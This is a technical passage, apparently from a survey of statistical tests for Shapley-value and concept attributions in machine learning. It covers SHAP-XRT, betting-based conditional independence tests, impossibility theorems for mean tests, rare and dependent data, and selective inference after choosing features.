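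### SHAP-XRT: a test behind each marginal contribution

*SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) connects Shapley values to hypothesis tests for a single input x. For a feature j and a coalition C that excludes it, the null hypothesis is that the model's output has the same distribution whether only the features in C keep their values from x or feature j keeps its value too. In both cases, the remaining features are sampled from their conditional distribution given the features that were kept. The marginal contribution of j to C is the difference between the mean outputs in the two cases.

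The test draws one output with feature j present and K outputs with it absent. Its p-value is

p = (1 + number of the K outputs at least as large as the one with j) / (K + 1).

A small p-value means that the feature raises the output. To detect features that lower it, the analyst can run the test on 1 − f.

The marginal contribution γ sets an upper bound on the expected p-value. Let a be a random output with feature j and b one without it, both between 0 and 1. The indicator that b is at least as large as a (1 if true, 0 if false) never exceeds 1 − (a − b). The average of this indicator is the probability that b is at least as large as a, so that probability is at most 1 − γ. For large K, it is the expected p-value.

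There is one such null hypothesis for every coalition without j. The global null hypothesis is that they are all true. Teneggi and colleagues test it with twice the average of the separate p-values, using the Shapley weights. For large K, the expected value of this combined p-value is at most

2(1 − φⱼ),

where φⱼ is the feature's Shapley value. The bound is 0.05 for a Shapley value of 0.975 and 0.2 for a Shapley value of 0.9. For values of 0.5 or less it is at least 1, so it gives no information. Since the credits add up to at most 1, no more than one feature can reach 0.975 unless others have negative credit.

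An exactly computed Shapley value of 0.3 still proves that the global null hypothesis is false, because if every null hypothesis were true, every marginal contribution would be zero, and so would the Shapley value. The bound requires such large values because the test compares single random outputs. Teneggi and colleagues note that if each comparison instead uses the average of very many outputs, the p-value for a coalition reaches its minimum, 1/(K + 1), whenever the marginal contribution is positive.

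A Shapley value of zero, however, does not establish independence. In the earlier example where f = x₁ and x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 10, the Shapley value at x₁ = 5 is zero. But learning x₁ narrows the output from that range to exactly 5, so the null hypothesis is false. Positive and negative contributions to different coalitions can also cancel to zero.

Teneggi and colleagues experimented with a network that detected malaria-infected cells in images of blood smears. They divided each image into four quadrants, so each quadrant's credit was an ordinary group total. When one quadrant contained the only infected cell, that quadrant's Shapley value was about 1, and the p-values for all eight coalitions of the other quadrants were close to zero. In another image, two quadrants contained infected cells, and each had a Shapley value of about 0.5. For one of them, the test rejected the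 four null hypotheses for coalitions without the other infected quadrant. The bound for the global null hypothesis was 2(1 − 0.5) = 1, even though that hypothesis was clearly false.

Averaging the eight p-values hides the four rejections. The standard Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by eight, would detect them if K were large enough.

### Three null hypotheses for concepts

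SHAP-XRT tests parts of the input. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) extends the approach to concepts inside a network. It uses image-text models such as CLIP, which represent images and phrases as lists of numbers in the same space. A photograph's score for "stripes" is the similarity between the photograph's list and the word's list, so nobody has to collect striped examples. The tests apply to the original classifier and don't require training a simpler substitute.

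For one class, such as "zebra", the null hypotheses are:

- Global: across all photographs, the zebra prediction is independent of the stripes score.
- Global conditional: the zebra prediction is independent of the stripes score once the scores for all the other listed concepts are known.
- Local conditional: for one photograph and a chosen set S of other concepts, fixing the stripes score at its observed value in addition to those in S does not change the distribution of the prediction.

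Either of the two global hypotheses can be true when the other is false. In the earlier watermark example, the global null hypothesis is true for the watermark x₁, but the conditional one is false because the prediction depends on x₁ once the brightness x₂ is known. If instead f = x₂ and x₁ always equals x₂, the global null hypothesis is false for x₁ and the conditional one is true.

A linear classifier's prediction and a concept score can be dependent even if the classifier's direction is perpendicular to the concept's, so comparing directions can't replace a test. For example, if the vectors are spread evenly over a sphere, a large value along one axis forces the values along the others to be small.

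The conditional test also depends on which concepts the analyst lists. Suppose a classifier uses only manes, but the list includes "stripes" and not "mane". Stripes can then help predict the output even when the scores for the other listed concepts are known, so the test can correctly reject the null hypothesis although the classifier does not use stripes.

### Rejecting when the wealth reaches 20

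Teneggi and Sulam test each hypothesis with a sequence of bets against it. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and after round t the wealth is

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ × (1 + vₜκₜ).

Before seeing the next data, the bettor chooses the fraction vₜ of the wealth to stake. The payoff κₜ lies between −1 and 1 and averages zero if the null hypothesis is true. The test rejects the null hypothesis at level α as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. In a fair game, wealth that starts at 1 and cannot become negative has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The analyst can therefore check after every round and stop at any time without raising the false positive rate above 5%.

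Each round of the global test uses two photographs, each with a prediction and a stripes score. Swapping the scores between the photographs produces two artificial pairs. A scoring function learned from earlier rounds rates how much each pair resembles real ones, and the payoff is positive if the real pairs get the higher rating. Under the null hypothesis that predictions and stripes scores are independent, real and artificial pairs have the same distribution, so a positive payoff is exactly as likely as a negative one of the same size.

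The conditional test replaces the photograph's stripes score with a random one that is plausible given its other concept scores. The local test compares predictions for two sets of randomly drawn image representations. Both sets match the photograph on the concepts in S, but only one is also required to match it on stripes.

The test rejects sooner when the dependence is stronger. If half the wealth is bet in every round and the payoff is always 0.5, wealth grows by 25% per round and passes 20 after 14 rounds. With payoffs of 0.1, this takes 62 rounds. Teneggi and Sulam use rejection times to rank concepts.

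The procedure for testing many concepts limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among all rejections. With 20 concepts and a limit of 5%, the wealth for the first concept must reach 400, for the second 200 and for the third about 133. This is stricter than necessary. The theorem behind the procedure allows 20 rejections if the wealth for every concept reaches 20, but the procedure makes none unless at least one reaches 400.

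### Results on artificial and real images

The simplest simulations use three normally distributed variables and a known response. Teneggi and Sulam ran each test 100 times with up to 1,000 samples. At the 5% level, the tests controlled false positives and rejected sooner when effects were stronger. But the conditional test almost never rejected when its scoring function used a linear measure of similarity, however strong the effect was. Using a measure that can distinguish any two distributions solved this.

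Another experiment used a network that was trained on 50,000 images of coloured digits and counted each kind of digit with over 99% accuracy. The tests examined whether the predicted number of red threes depended on the other digits. They again controlled false positives for digits independent of red threes. With only 100 samples, however, the conditional test ranked the irrelevant blue twos above the relevant green fives.

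In these images, the number of green fives affected the number of red threes only if there were orange threes. The local test found this pattern with up to 400 draws per image, while GradCAM heat maps highlighted only the red threes. Teneggi and Sulam regard this as a shortcoming of the heat maps, but I think the heat maps may correctly show what the network uses. A network that counted red threes perfectly and ignored green fives would produce the same test result, because the two counts are related in the data. Like conditional removal, these tests detect what a concept reveals about the prediction, which can differ from what the network uses to compute it.

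Teneggi and Sulam compared eight image-text models on real photographs. The table shows how well the results matched human annotations of each animal's attributes, and how similarly the models ranked the concepts (1 means identical rankings). An F1 score measures the match by combining the share of selected concepts that are correct with the share of correct concepts that were selected.

| Photographs | Test | Concepts | Maximum samples | Match with annotations | Agreement between models |
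|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 animal species | Global | 20 per species | 400 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 10 animal species | Global conditional | 20 per species | 800 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 10 bird species | Local, with one other concept fixed | 14 per image | 200 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| 10 varied classes | Global | 20 per model | 400 | No annotations | 0.51 |
| 10 varied classes | Global conditional | 20 per model | 800 | No annotations | 0.54 |
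| 10 varied classes | Local, with one other concept fixed | 14 per image | 200 | No annotations | 0.59 |

The animal results are less impressive than they look, because choosing attributes at random would score 0.5 on average. Each species had ten of the 20 attributes, and the analysis selected the top ten. A linear concept bottleneck model scored 0.53. The annotations are also an imperfect standard, because an attribute that a species lacks can still affect the prediction. For instance, a high score for stripes could make a classifier less confident that an image shows an elephant.

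The bird results are better partly because the task was easier. The concept values came directly from the annotations, and the present attributes in each test were those most distinctive of the species. Fixing four other concepts instead of one reduced the match to 0.88. Teneggi and Sulam expected this, because a concept adds less when several others are already known.

### The Shah-Peters theorem

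The main objection to conditional tests comes from a theorem that Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters published in 2020. It applies to continuous variables, such as concept scores. Suppose a test of conditional independence keeps false positives at or below 5% for every distribution in which the null hypothesis is true. Then, however large the sample, its power is at most 5% against every alternative, which is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

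This is because a continuous variable can encode information in very small differences between its values. Suppose the zebra prediction depends on stripes even when the mane score is known. We can change the mane scores very slightly so that their distant decimal places encode the stripes score. The exact mane score then determines the stripes score, which makes the conditional null hypothesis true. But the data look almost the same as before, so a test that rejects the null for the original data will usually also reject it for the altered data, which is a false positive.

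The theorem does not affect the global test, because swapping scores between photographs is valid without knowledge of their distribution. For the conditional test, Teneggi and Sulam avoid the theorem by assuming that the analyst can draw a concept's score from its true distribution given the other scores. Real and resampled scores are then interchangeable under the null hypothesis, however complicated the classifier is. This approach is reasonable when unlabelled photographs are plentiful, because estimating the distribution does not require class labels.

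Teneggi and Sulam approximate this distribution as follows:

1. Give each photograph in a reference set a weight that is larger the closer its other concept scores are to those of the photograph under test.
2. Choose a reference photograph at random in proportion to these weights.
3. Take its score for the concept under test and add a little random noise.

The local test extends this method to draw the missing concept scores, then uses the real image with the closest scores. The bird experiment instead draws at random from images with matching annotations.

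The weights must be broad enough to include many photographs but narrow enough to make the comparison specific. Teneggi and Sulam set the effective number of photographs to 2,000. This is 21% of the 9,469 training images in the set of ten varied classes, and more than any one class contains. For a typical photograph, weights this broad would preserve only about a quarter of the true relation between the tested concept and the others, according to a rough calculation that assumes 19 other concepts with independent, normally distributed scores. Real concept scores are correlated, so the loss could be smaller.

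Such a loss can cause false positives. If a prediction depends only on "mane", and "tail" is correlated with "mane", then real "tail" scores will match the predictions better than resampled ones. The bettor profits from this difference, so more data makes a false rejection more likely.

The approximate sampler must be very accurate to guarantee a low false positive rate. Suppose that, in each round, the probability of any event under the sampler is within δ of its true probability. Over 800 rounds, this error can raise the false positive rate by as much as 800δ. If the rate is at most 5% with exact sampling, guaranteeing at most 10% with the approximate sampler requires a δ of about 0.00006 or less. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual increase may be much smaller. But the simulations that checked false positives used the exact conditional distribution, so they provide no evidence about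 the approximate one.

An analyst can check the sampler by inventing a prediction that depends only on the other concepts, such as a formula based on their scores. This makes the conditional null hypothesis true. If the test rejects it in much more than 5% of separate samples of photographs, the sampler is not accurate enough.

### Dependence without a division of credit

Owen values divide a prediction among groups, while these tests only detect dependence. If a test rejects after 14 rounds for one concept and after 62 for another, the evidence per round is stronger for the first, but neither number measures a share of the prediction. Rejection times have no meaningful total, and they also depend on the betting strategy and the measure of similarity.

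The conditional test also differs from the Shapley value in how it treats redundant concepts. Suppose a list contains both "stripes" and "striped pattern", with almost identical scores in every photograph. Given either score, the other adds almost nothing, so the test may not reject the null hypothesis for either concept. A Shapley value would split the credit between them, because each is useful in coalitions without the other. Grouping can solve this problem for the test as well, because the analyst can resample both scores together, given the remaining concepts, and the argument that the bet is fair still holds. Teneggi and Sulam test only single concepts.

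The tests can detect effects that don't show up in the credits. When a concept changes the spread of the predictions without changing their average, its marginal contribution is zero, but a test that compares whole distributions can still reject the null hypothesis. An analyst who wants to know whether a concept matters and how much can run such a test and also compute a confidence interval for the group total.

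## Sparse concepts, skewed attributions and small samples

Wang and colleagues recommend their chi-square test for "sparse or skewed distributions and small sample sizes". "Sparse" can mean that few groups matter, perhaps one in 500, or that a concept is absent from most inputs, so nearly all of its credits are small and a few are very large. The paper's simulations cover only the first case, but the second is common in practice, since most photographs show no stripes and most sentences contain no legal terms.

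### Simulations with few important groups

Wang and colleagues generated credits for 20, 100 or 500 groups and 50, 300 or 600 inputs. Every group's credits had a variance of 4, and every pair of groups had the same correlation: 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. (The text gives the highest value as 0.9, but the table of results gives 0.8.) The noise behind the credits had one of three distributions:

- normal
- t with four degrees of freedom, which is symmetric with heavy tails
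- chi-square with one degree of freedom, shifted to a mean of zero, which is strongly skewed

The table shows how often each test rejected a true null hypothesis at the 5% level. The Wald test has results only where there were more inputs than groups. Each setting had 10,000 runs, so a test with a true size of 5% should usually reject in between 4.6% and 5.4% of them.

| Noise | Chi-square test | Chen and Qin's test | Wald test |
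|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.8% to 5.9% | 5.9% to 7.7% | 4.9% to 6.7% |
| t | 4.9% to 5.9% | 6.0% to 7.7% | 6.1% to 7.6% |
| Skewed | 4.8% to 5.9% | 6.1% to 7.8% | 6.3% to 7.7% |

The chi-square test did best in the simulation, but that is weak evidence of how it would do on neural networks, because Wang and colleagues drew the credits directly from a formula, with no model, features or removal rule. They also never used fewer than 20 groups, so the results do not cover a test of one concept.

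The paper's theorem requires finite eighth moments, but the t noise has four degrees of freedom, so even its fourth moment is infinite. The test still had roughly the right size, so the condition is stricter than necessary in these settings.

The skewed noise was a milder challenge than its skewness of 2.8 suggests, because the simulation mixes the noise terms to make the groups correlated. When the groups are strongly correlated, the test statistic depends mostly on their shared component, which is an average of all the independent noise terms. With 20 groups, averaging reduces the skewness to 2.8/√20, or about 0.6. With 500 groups, it is about 0.1.

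To measure power, Wang and colleagues made some of the means nonzero. In the sparse setting, they gave one group a mean of 0.5, or a few groups if there were more groups than inputs. In the setting they call dense, they gave smaller means to 5 of 20, 10 of 100 or 23 of 500 groups. The table shows the reported power at a correlation of 0.5.

| Setting | Chi-square test | Chen and Qin's test | Wald test |
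|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 61% to 88% | 40% to 83% | 40% to 81% |
| Dense | 82% to 99% | 82% to 99.6% | 81% to 99% |

These figures do not match the printed design. With 20 groups, 50 inputs and normal noise, the one nonzero mean adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the expected value of Chen and Qin's test statistic, whose standard deviation is about 1.2, so their test should detect the effect only about 8% of the time. The reported rate is 40%. With 600 inputs, the Wald test should detect the effect almost every time, not the reported 56%. The code may have used other means or variances. Until someone repeats the simulation, the claim that the chi-square test has more power than its rivals lacks reliable support.

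### A concept in 1% of inputs

Suppose a model adds 100 points to its score whenever a photograph shows stripes, and 1% of photographs do. If the background comes from the same population, the credit for stripes is +99 for a striped photograph and −1 for any other. The mean is 0.01 × 99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0, so the null hypothesis of a zero signed mean is true. The skewness of these credits is about 9.8, far above the simulated noise's 2.8.

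A random sample of 50 photographs has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of containing no stripes. Every credit is then −1, so the sample standard deviation is zero and the t-statistic is undefined. In practice, a little estimation noise in the credits would make the t-statistic a huge negative number. The t-test therefore rejects the true null hypothesis in about 60% of samples and suggests that stripes lower the average score, although in this model they can only raise it.

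| Photographs | Expected number with stripes | False rejections at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 300 | 3 | 20% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 7% |

With 300 photographs, the test rejects if none of them shows stripes, which happens in 5% of samples, or if only one does, which happens in 15%. In the second case the t-statistic is −2.0, just past the cutoff. The number of photographs that show the concept is therefore a better guide to the reliability of the test than the total number.

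For a single group, the chi-square test has nearly the same cutoff as the t-test and fails in the same way. Adding more groups does not necessarily help. Suppose the analyst adds 19 uncorrelated groups whose credits have mean 0 and variance 1. If none of the 50 photographs shows stripes, the stripes column adds 1 to the test statistic, whose estimated standard deviation is about 0.12. The standardised result is about 8 and the cutoff is 1.80, so this test also rejects in about 60% of samples.

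The theorem's moment condition does not rule out this problem, because bounded credits have finite moments of every order. The problem also differs from a degenerate null, where the leading random term vanishes. Here the true variance is 99, but most samples of 50 show no sign of it.

### The Bahadur-Savage theorem

A better test of the mean cannot solve this problem without further assumptions. Bahadur and Savage (1956) showed in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that a test that wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time for every distribution with a finite mean also detects any real effect at most 5% of the time.

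*Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) gives a short proof for tests based on betting. The same argument works for other tests:

1. Suppose credits have a mean of 1, and a test with 50 inputs detects this 90% of the time.
2. Replace each credit with −999 with probability 0.001. The new mean is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 999 = 0, so the null hypothesis is now true.
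3. A sample of 50 contains no −999 with probability 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. Such a sample looks exactly like one from the original distribution, so the test rejects the true null hypothesis at least 0.95 × 90%, or about 86%, of the time.
4. Making the extreme value rarer and larger brings the false positive rate as close to 90% as one likes.

Confidence intervals have the same problem. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) explains that any method that always gives an interval of finite length has a worst-case error probability of one, meaning that for some distributions the interval almost never contains the true mean.

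For any particular concept, the size of the t-test approaches 5% as the sample grows, but no sample size is large enough for every concept. For example, a concept that occurs once in two million inputs is absent from about 60% of samples of a million inputs, just as stripes are from samples of 50. *On the T-test* (2020) warns for this reason that the test's result can be misleading even with large samples.

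### Tests that use known limits

The proof works only if the analyst cannot rule out extreme values. If the model's output is a probability, every marginal contribution and every group total lies between −1 and 1, so a credit of −999 is impossible. Raw scores, such as a network's outputs before they are converted to probabilities, may have no known limits.

A limit on one side is enough to test for an effect in one direction. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, developed tests of whether the mean of nonnegative data exceeds 1. Adding 1 to every credit in the stripes example gives values of 0 or 100 with a mean of 1, which fits this setting. The number of striped photographs has a binomial distribution, so the exact p-value is the probability of seeing at least that many if 1% of photographs have stripes. The p-value is 0.089 with two striped photographs out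 of 50 and 0.014 with three.

Zhu and Duchi extended this binomial p-value to any nonnegative data. They also proved that an older statistic is a valid p-value at any sample size:

p = the minimum, over t between 0 and 1, of Π 1 / (1 + t(xᵢ − 1)),

where the product runs over all the data values xᵢ. For the same two samples, this gives 0.27 and 0.053, so it is weaker here. It can do better when the evidence comes from several moderately large values. Taking the smaller of two p-values normally produces too many false positives, but Zhu and Duchi proved that it is valid for this pair.

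The comparison covered six distributions, with 1,024 runs per setting. The t-test was invalid, as expected. For the five distributions with finite variance, the extended binomial test had nearly as much power as the t-test by 1,000 observations.

The lower limit of −1 protects only against falsely concluding that the mean is positive. In the stripes example, most false rejections wrongly indicate a negative mean, because the sample contains too few large positive credits. A valid test for a negative mean needs an upper limit. Both limits must come from knowledge of the model. The largest credit in the sample is not a safe upper limit, because the sample may be missing a striped photograph with a larger credit.

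Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct confidence intervals for the mean of a variable that has both a lower and an upper limit. They use the same kind of betting as the tests in the previous section, with a separate game for each candidate mean. A 95% interval contains every candidate against which the bettor's wealth has stayed below 20.

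Suppose stripes raise a predicted probability from 0 to 1, so the credits are +0.99 and −0.01 instead of +99 and −1. A bettor who tests a mean of zero by staking everything on negative credits gains only 1% on each photograph without stripes. The bettor's wealth is 1.64 after 50 such photographs and takes 302 in a row to reach 20, so the method does not reject a mean of zero after 50, even though every credit is negative. The bettor would also lose 99% of this wealth on a single striped photograph.

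Simpler intervals use the limits but ignore how much the credits vary. For 300 credits between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 0.16 whatever the data. Betting intervals adapt to the variance and were much narrower in Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's simulations.

The flexibility to stop betting at any time can reduce a test's power. Statisticians often compare tests on effects that shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows, so that the problem stays equally hard. Zhu and Duchi proved that against such effects, the power of any test with this flexibility falls to its false positive rate. The betting tests in their simulations lost power in larger samples for this reason. More data still helps when the effect size is fixed. An analyst who chooses the sample size in advance and needs only a one-sided test will usually do better with the extended binomial test.

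### Sign flips and resampling

A sign-flip test does not rely on large-sample approximations. It multiplies each input's credits by +1 or −1 at random, recalculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis if the actual average is further from zero than 95% of the random ones. With several groups, flipping all of an input's credits together preserves the correlation between groups.

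This test is exact at any sample size if the credits are symmetric around zero, even with heavy tails, so it would suit the normal and t noise in Wang and colleagues' simulations. But like the Wilcoxon test, it tests for symmetry, and credits for a rare concept are very asymmetric. If all 50 credits are −1, random signs will almost never produce an average as extreme as −1, so the test rejects. In the stripes example, it rejects in about 60% of samples of 50 photographs and 20% of samples of 300, and these are almost exactly the samples in which the t-test rejects.

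The ordinary bootstrap has a similar weakness. If no observed photograph shows stripes, none of its new samples will either.

### Sampling more photographs with stripes

An analyst who can find striped photographs cheaply does not have to wait for them to turn up at random. One could explain 100 striped photographs and 200 others, then weight the two averages by how common each kind is:

0.01 × 99 + 0.99 × (−1) = 0.

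The weights are essential because the unweighted average of the 300 credits is about +32, which would easily be significant in a t-test. That result would be correct for an artificial population in which a third of photographs have stripes, but wrong for the original one. The background should also stay the same, because drawing it from the enriched sample would change the credits to about +67 and −33.

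The share of striped photographs is usually unknown, but a concept detector may be able to estimate it without computing any Shapley values. If the detector checks 10,000 random photographs, the standard error of the share is about 0.001. The two kinds of photograph differ by 100 in credit, so the standard error of the weighted average is about 0.1, compared with 0.57 from explaining 300 random photographs. The weighted method is almost six times as precise for the same number of explanations.

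The detector does not have to be perfect, because the weighted average is valid for any division of the photographs, as long as the analyst samples randomly within each part. But if the detector misses one striped photograph in ten, about 0.1% of the photographs it labels as unstriped will still have stripes, so the original problem remains on a smaller scale.

For many purposes, the average credit among striped photographs is more useful than the overall mean. In this example that average is +99, and a few striped photographs are enough to show that it is large.

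An analyst should report how many inputs contain the concept. If none of n random inputs contains it, the 95% upper limit on its frequency is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 5.8% for 50 inputs and 1.0% for 300. In a sample of 50 photographs without stripes, the average credit is −1. But if a striped photograph can receive +99 and up to 5.8% of photographs have stripes, the true mean could be as high as +4.8, so the sample does not establish that it is negative.

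### Borrowing data from normal operation

Takada and Shingaki (2026) address another kind of scarcity in *What Moved the Alarm Score?* After an alarm in an industrial system, engineers have plenty of data from normal operation but little from the incident. The method uses Shapley values to divide the change in the alarm score among the equations that link the variables in a causal model and the distributions of the random disturbances. A variant based on Owen values groups each variable's equation with its disturbance.

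The method first fits its equations to the normal data, then uses the incident data only to estimate how the equations changed. Takada and Shingaki tested it on 30 simulated pairs of systems with 100 variables. Five equation changes in each pair affected the score. With the largest incident samples, the method's top five equations included 69% of these changes on average, compared with 39% for a version that used only incident data.

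This approach needs strong assumptions: linear equations, a known causal order, independent observations, disturbances without heavy tails and a small total change. Even then, with unlimited normal data, halving the error bound for the changed coefficients requires 16 times as much incident data. Takada and Shingaki prove that the method can find the most important players in large samples, but do not provide a significance test. The same idea might help estimate credits for rare concepts, but it would not make a t-test of those credits valid.

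### Dependent observations

Most of these methods also assume that the inputs are independent. Wang and colleagues' simulated inputs were independent, but their bond data contain an average of about 3.6 records for each of the 576 firms. If every firm had the same number of records, and the credits for any two records from the same firm had correlation r, the variance of the average credit would be 1 + 2.6r times the value from the usual formula.

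With r = 0.5, this factor is 2.3. A t-test of one group at the 5% level would then reject a true null hypothesis about 20% of the time. The joint chi-square test can reject far more often, about 79% of the time with 16 uncorrelated groups. This is because dependence inflates every group's squared average, and these increases add up across groups while the random fluctuations partly cancel.

The chi-square statistic averages the products of credits over pairs of inputs, so leaving out pairs from the same firm would remove this bias. The analyst would also have to recalculate the variance. A simpler solution is to average the credits within each firm and treat the 576 firms as the observations. This tests a slightly different average, because every firm counts equally however many bonds it issued. To keep the original average, the analyst can use a cluster-robust standard error, with the variance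 calculated from the firms' totals. A sign-flip test can flip all of a firm's credits together.

These corrections still do not account for the economic conditions that firms share. Combining all records from the same year would account for them, but the data cover only 28 years, so the large-sample approximations would be based on at most 28 observations.

Betting intervals allow for some dependence between credits, but the expected value of each credit must stay the same whatever the earlier credits were. Bond records break this rule if a high credit for one of a firm's bonds makes a high credit for its next bond more likely. Random draws from a fixed dataset satisfy the rule if the analyst puts each record back before drawing the next, and Waudby-Smith and Ramdas have another version of the interval for draws without replacement. With either kind of draw, the interval estimates the average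 credit in that dataset, not the average for future bonds.

Text can have far stronger dependence, because one document contains many tokens, the words or word pieces that a language model processes. Suppose an analyst has credits for 20,000 tokens from 40 documents of equal length, and tokens in the same document have a correlation of only 0.05. The variance of the average is about 26 times what the usual formula gives, and a t-test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis about 70% of the time. The analyst should treat each document as one observation, which gives a sample size of 40.

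Rare concepts in text also tend to cluster. A legal term might appear 200 times in a sample of 100 documents, all in the same contract. The 200 attributions show how the model treats the term in that contract, but they are only one observation of how it treats the term across documents.

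## Groups chosen from the data and many groups tested at once

The tests so far assume that the analyst chose the group before looking at the results. But analysts often compute credits for many groups and then test the one that stands out. Its p-value is then too small, even if the sample is large and the credits are normally distributed.

Suppose 20 groups have independent credits and every true mean is zero. An analyst picks the group whose t-statistic is furthest from zero and compares it with the usual cutoff of 1.96. Each group has a 5% chance of passing this cutoff, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The selected group typically has a p-value of about 0.03. The correct cutoff is 3.02, because the largest of 20 null statistics in absolute value exceeds it only 5% of the time.

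Building a group from the credits produces more false positives than picking one of the existing groups. Suppose the 20 groups are single patches, and the analyst combines all those with a positive average credit into one "concept". About ten patches qualify, and their combined average is typically 2.5 standard errors above zero. A test with the cutoff of 1.96 then gives a false positive about 80% of the time. Even the cutoff of 3.02 gives one about 20% of the time, because the analyst has in effect searched through about a million (2²⁰) possible groups.

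### Concepts that come from the data

The risk depends on what information the analyst used to form the groups. Colour segmentation uses only the image, but O-Shap merges segments according to the model's scores and ShapBPT splits the regions with the most credit, so both use information closely related to what a later test would examine. Clusters of network activity are also risky, because credits depend on that activity and the clusters may reflect chance patterns in the sample. With sparse autoencoders, the main problem is the number of candidates. If all 32,768 features in a dictionary were irrelevant, testing each one at the 5% level would still select about 1,600.

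The simplest remedy is sample splitting, which means choosing the groups on one part of the data and testing them on another. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected autoencoder features on 7,063 prompts and used another 1,755 to measure the effects of changing them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a three-way split of 1,200 text sequences, with 60% for training the autoencoder, 20% for choosing each feature's concept and 20% for judging it. The top tokens of the twelve features that first looked most selective occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few for an experiment. Searches for extreme scores tend to favour rare features, whose scores are the noisiest.

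Testing on new data does not help if the test measures the wrong quantity. Guo and colleagues predicted in two ways how setting a feature to zero would change the model's output. In cases with a nonzero effect, predictions from the model's gradients had the right sign 91% to 97% of the time, but those from a linear fit between feature and output did only 17% to 35% of the time.

### Selective inference for Shapley-selected features

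Selective inference lets an analyst choose a group and test it with the same data. It compares the result only with hypothetical datasets that would have led to the same choice. In the example with 20 groups, suppose the largest statistic is 2.5 and the second largest is 2.0. The top group would not have been chosen if its statistic were below 2.0, so its p-value is the chance of exceeding 2.5 divided by the chance of exceeding 2.0, which is 0.012/0.046 = 0.27. If the second largest statistic were 1.5, the p-value would be 0.09.

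Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models*, apply this idea to features with high Shapley scores. The method has five steps:

1. Fit regressions of the outcome on every coalition of features, using flexible curves and a penalty on large coefficients. Cross-validation chooses the size of the penalty.
2. Score each feature by how much it reduces the penalised loss, averaged over coalitions with Shapley weights, and select the k features with the highest scores.
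3. To test a selected feature, isolate the part of the outcomes that is relevant to its null hypothesis. Let r be the length of this part, divided by the standard deviation of the noise.
4. Hold everything else about the outcomes fixed and find all values of r that would have led to the same k features and the same penalty. This is the conditioning event.
5. Calculate the probability that r is at least as large as observed, given that it is one of these values.

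Without selection, r would have a chi distribution (the distribution of the square root of a chi-square variable) under the null hypothesis. Step 5 truncates this distribution to the values of r from step 4. These values are easy to find because every score and every cross-validation error is a quadratic function of the outcomes. For example, if two of ten features and one of 17 penalties were selected, finding the values requires solving 32 quadratic inequalities in r.

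Shida and colleagues tested the method on outcomes that were pure noise, with 20 to 60 observations and 10,000 datasets per setting. At the 5% level, it rejected the null hypothesis in 4.6% to 5.2% of datasets, compared with 14% to 26% for a chi test that ignored selection. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplied the p-value by 1,530, the number of possible combinations of penalty, selected pair and tested feature, almost never rejected it.

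| Observations drawn from each of eight real datasets | Rejections with selective inference | Rejections with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11% to 77% | 0% to 8% |
| 40 | 18% to 96% | 1% to 71% |
| 60 | 26% to 98% | 3% to 98% |

These rates measure power only if the selected features matter. They also depend on an assumed noise variance, but the method's guarantee requires independent normal noise with a known variance.

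The null hypothesis for a feature is that adding it to a coalition of the other selected features would never reduce the loss, even if the outcomes had no noise. Shida and colleagues show that two correlated features can share the same null hypothesis, so the test of one also responds to the effect of the other. The experiments selected two features each time, and features in a finite sample are almost never exactly uncorrelated. It is therefore safest to read a rejection as evidence that at least one of the two features matters, though not necessarily the one tested.

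The method tests single features. It should also work with each group treated as a player if the groups are fixed in advance, because the losses would still be quadratic in the outcomes, but Shida and colleagues do not try this. Loftus and Taylor (2015), in *Selective inference in regression models with groups of variables*, had already developed a truncated chi test for groups that a stepwise regression selects. In their example with health data from California counties, each group is a single variable, and the regression chose eight of 31 predictors. Ordinary tests gave five of them p-values of 0.005 or less, but after correction for the selection only one p-value was below 0.05.

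Neither method applies directly to the credits of a trained network. Both rely on random noise in real outcomes, but a fixed network always gives the same output for the same input. *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Neural Network-based Image Segmentation by Selective Inference* (2020) and *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (2023) extend selective inference to image regions that a network finds, but not to Owen values.

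### The φ-test

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-test*, proposed a procedure that ranks a trained model's features by mean absolute SHAP value, keeps the top ones, and fits a linear model to predict the trained model's output from them. The lasso or stepwise regression then narrows the list. The p-values come from a truncated normal distribution, which accounts for this second selection.

The first selection is a problem because the theory treats the SHAP ranking as fixed, but SHAP values are computed from the same model outputs that the regression is then fitted to. For example, if f = 2x₁ + x₂, the coefficient 2 determines both the SHAP values of x₁ and its regression coefficient. The theory also assumes that the outputs equal a linear function plus independent normal noise. For a fixed network, the "noise" is the part of the output that the linear model does not capture.

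The null hypothesis is also about the linear coefficient, not the Shapley value. If f = x₁² and x₁ is symmetric around zero, the coefficient is zero even though x₁ alone determines the output.

In their experiments, Kim, Choi and colleagues avoided the first problem by selecting features on one half of the training data and running ordinary t-tests on the other. The results therefore do not test the truncated normal theory. A later version of the paper, renamed *φ-Table*, drops the noise assumption and gives intervals for the best linear approximation to the model, but still treats the selected features as fixed. The intervals contained the reference coefficients 97% to 100% of the time on six of seven datasets, and 75% of the time on the seventh, California housing prices. The original paper leaves groups of features to future work.

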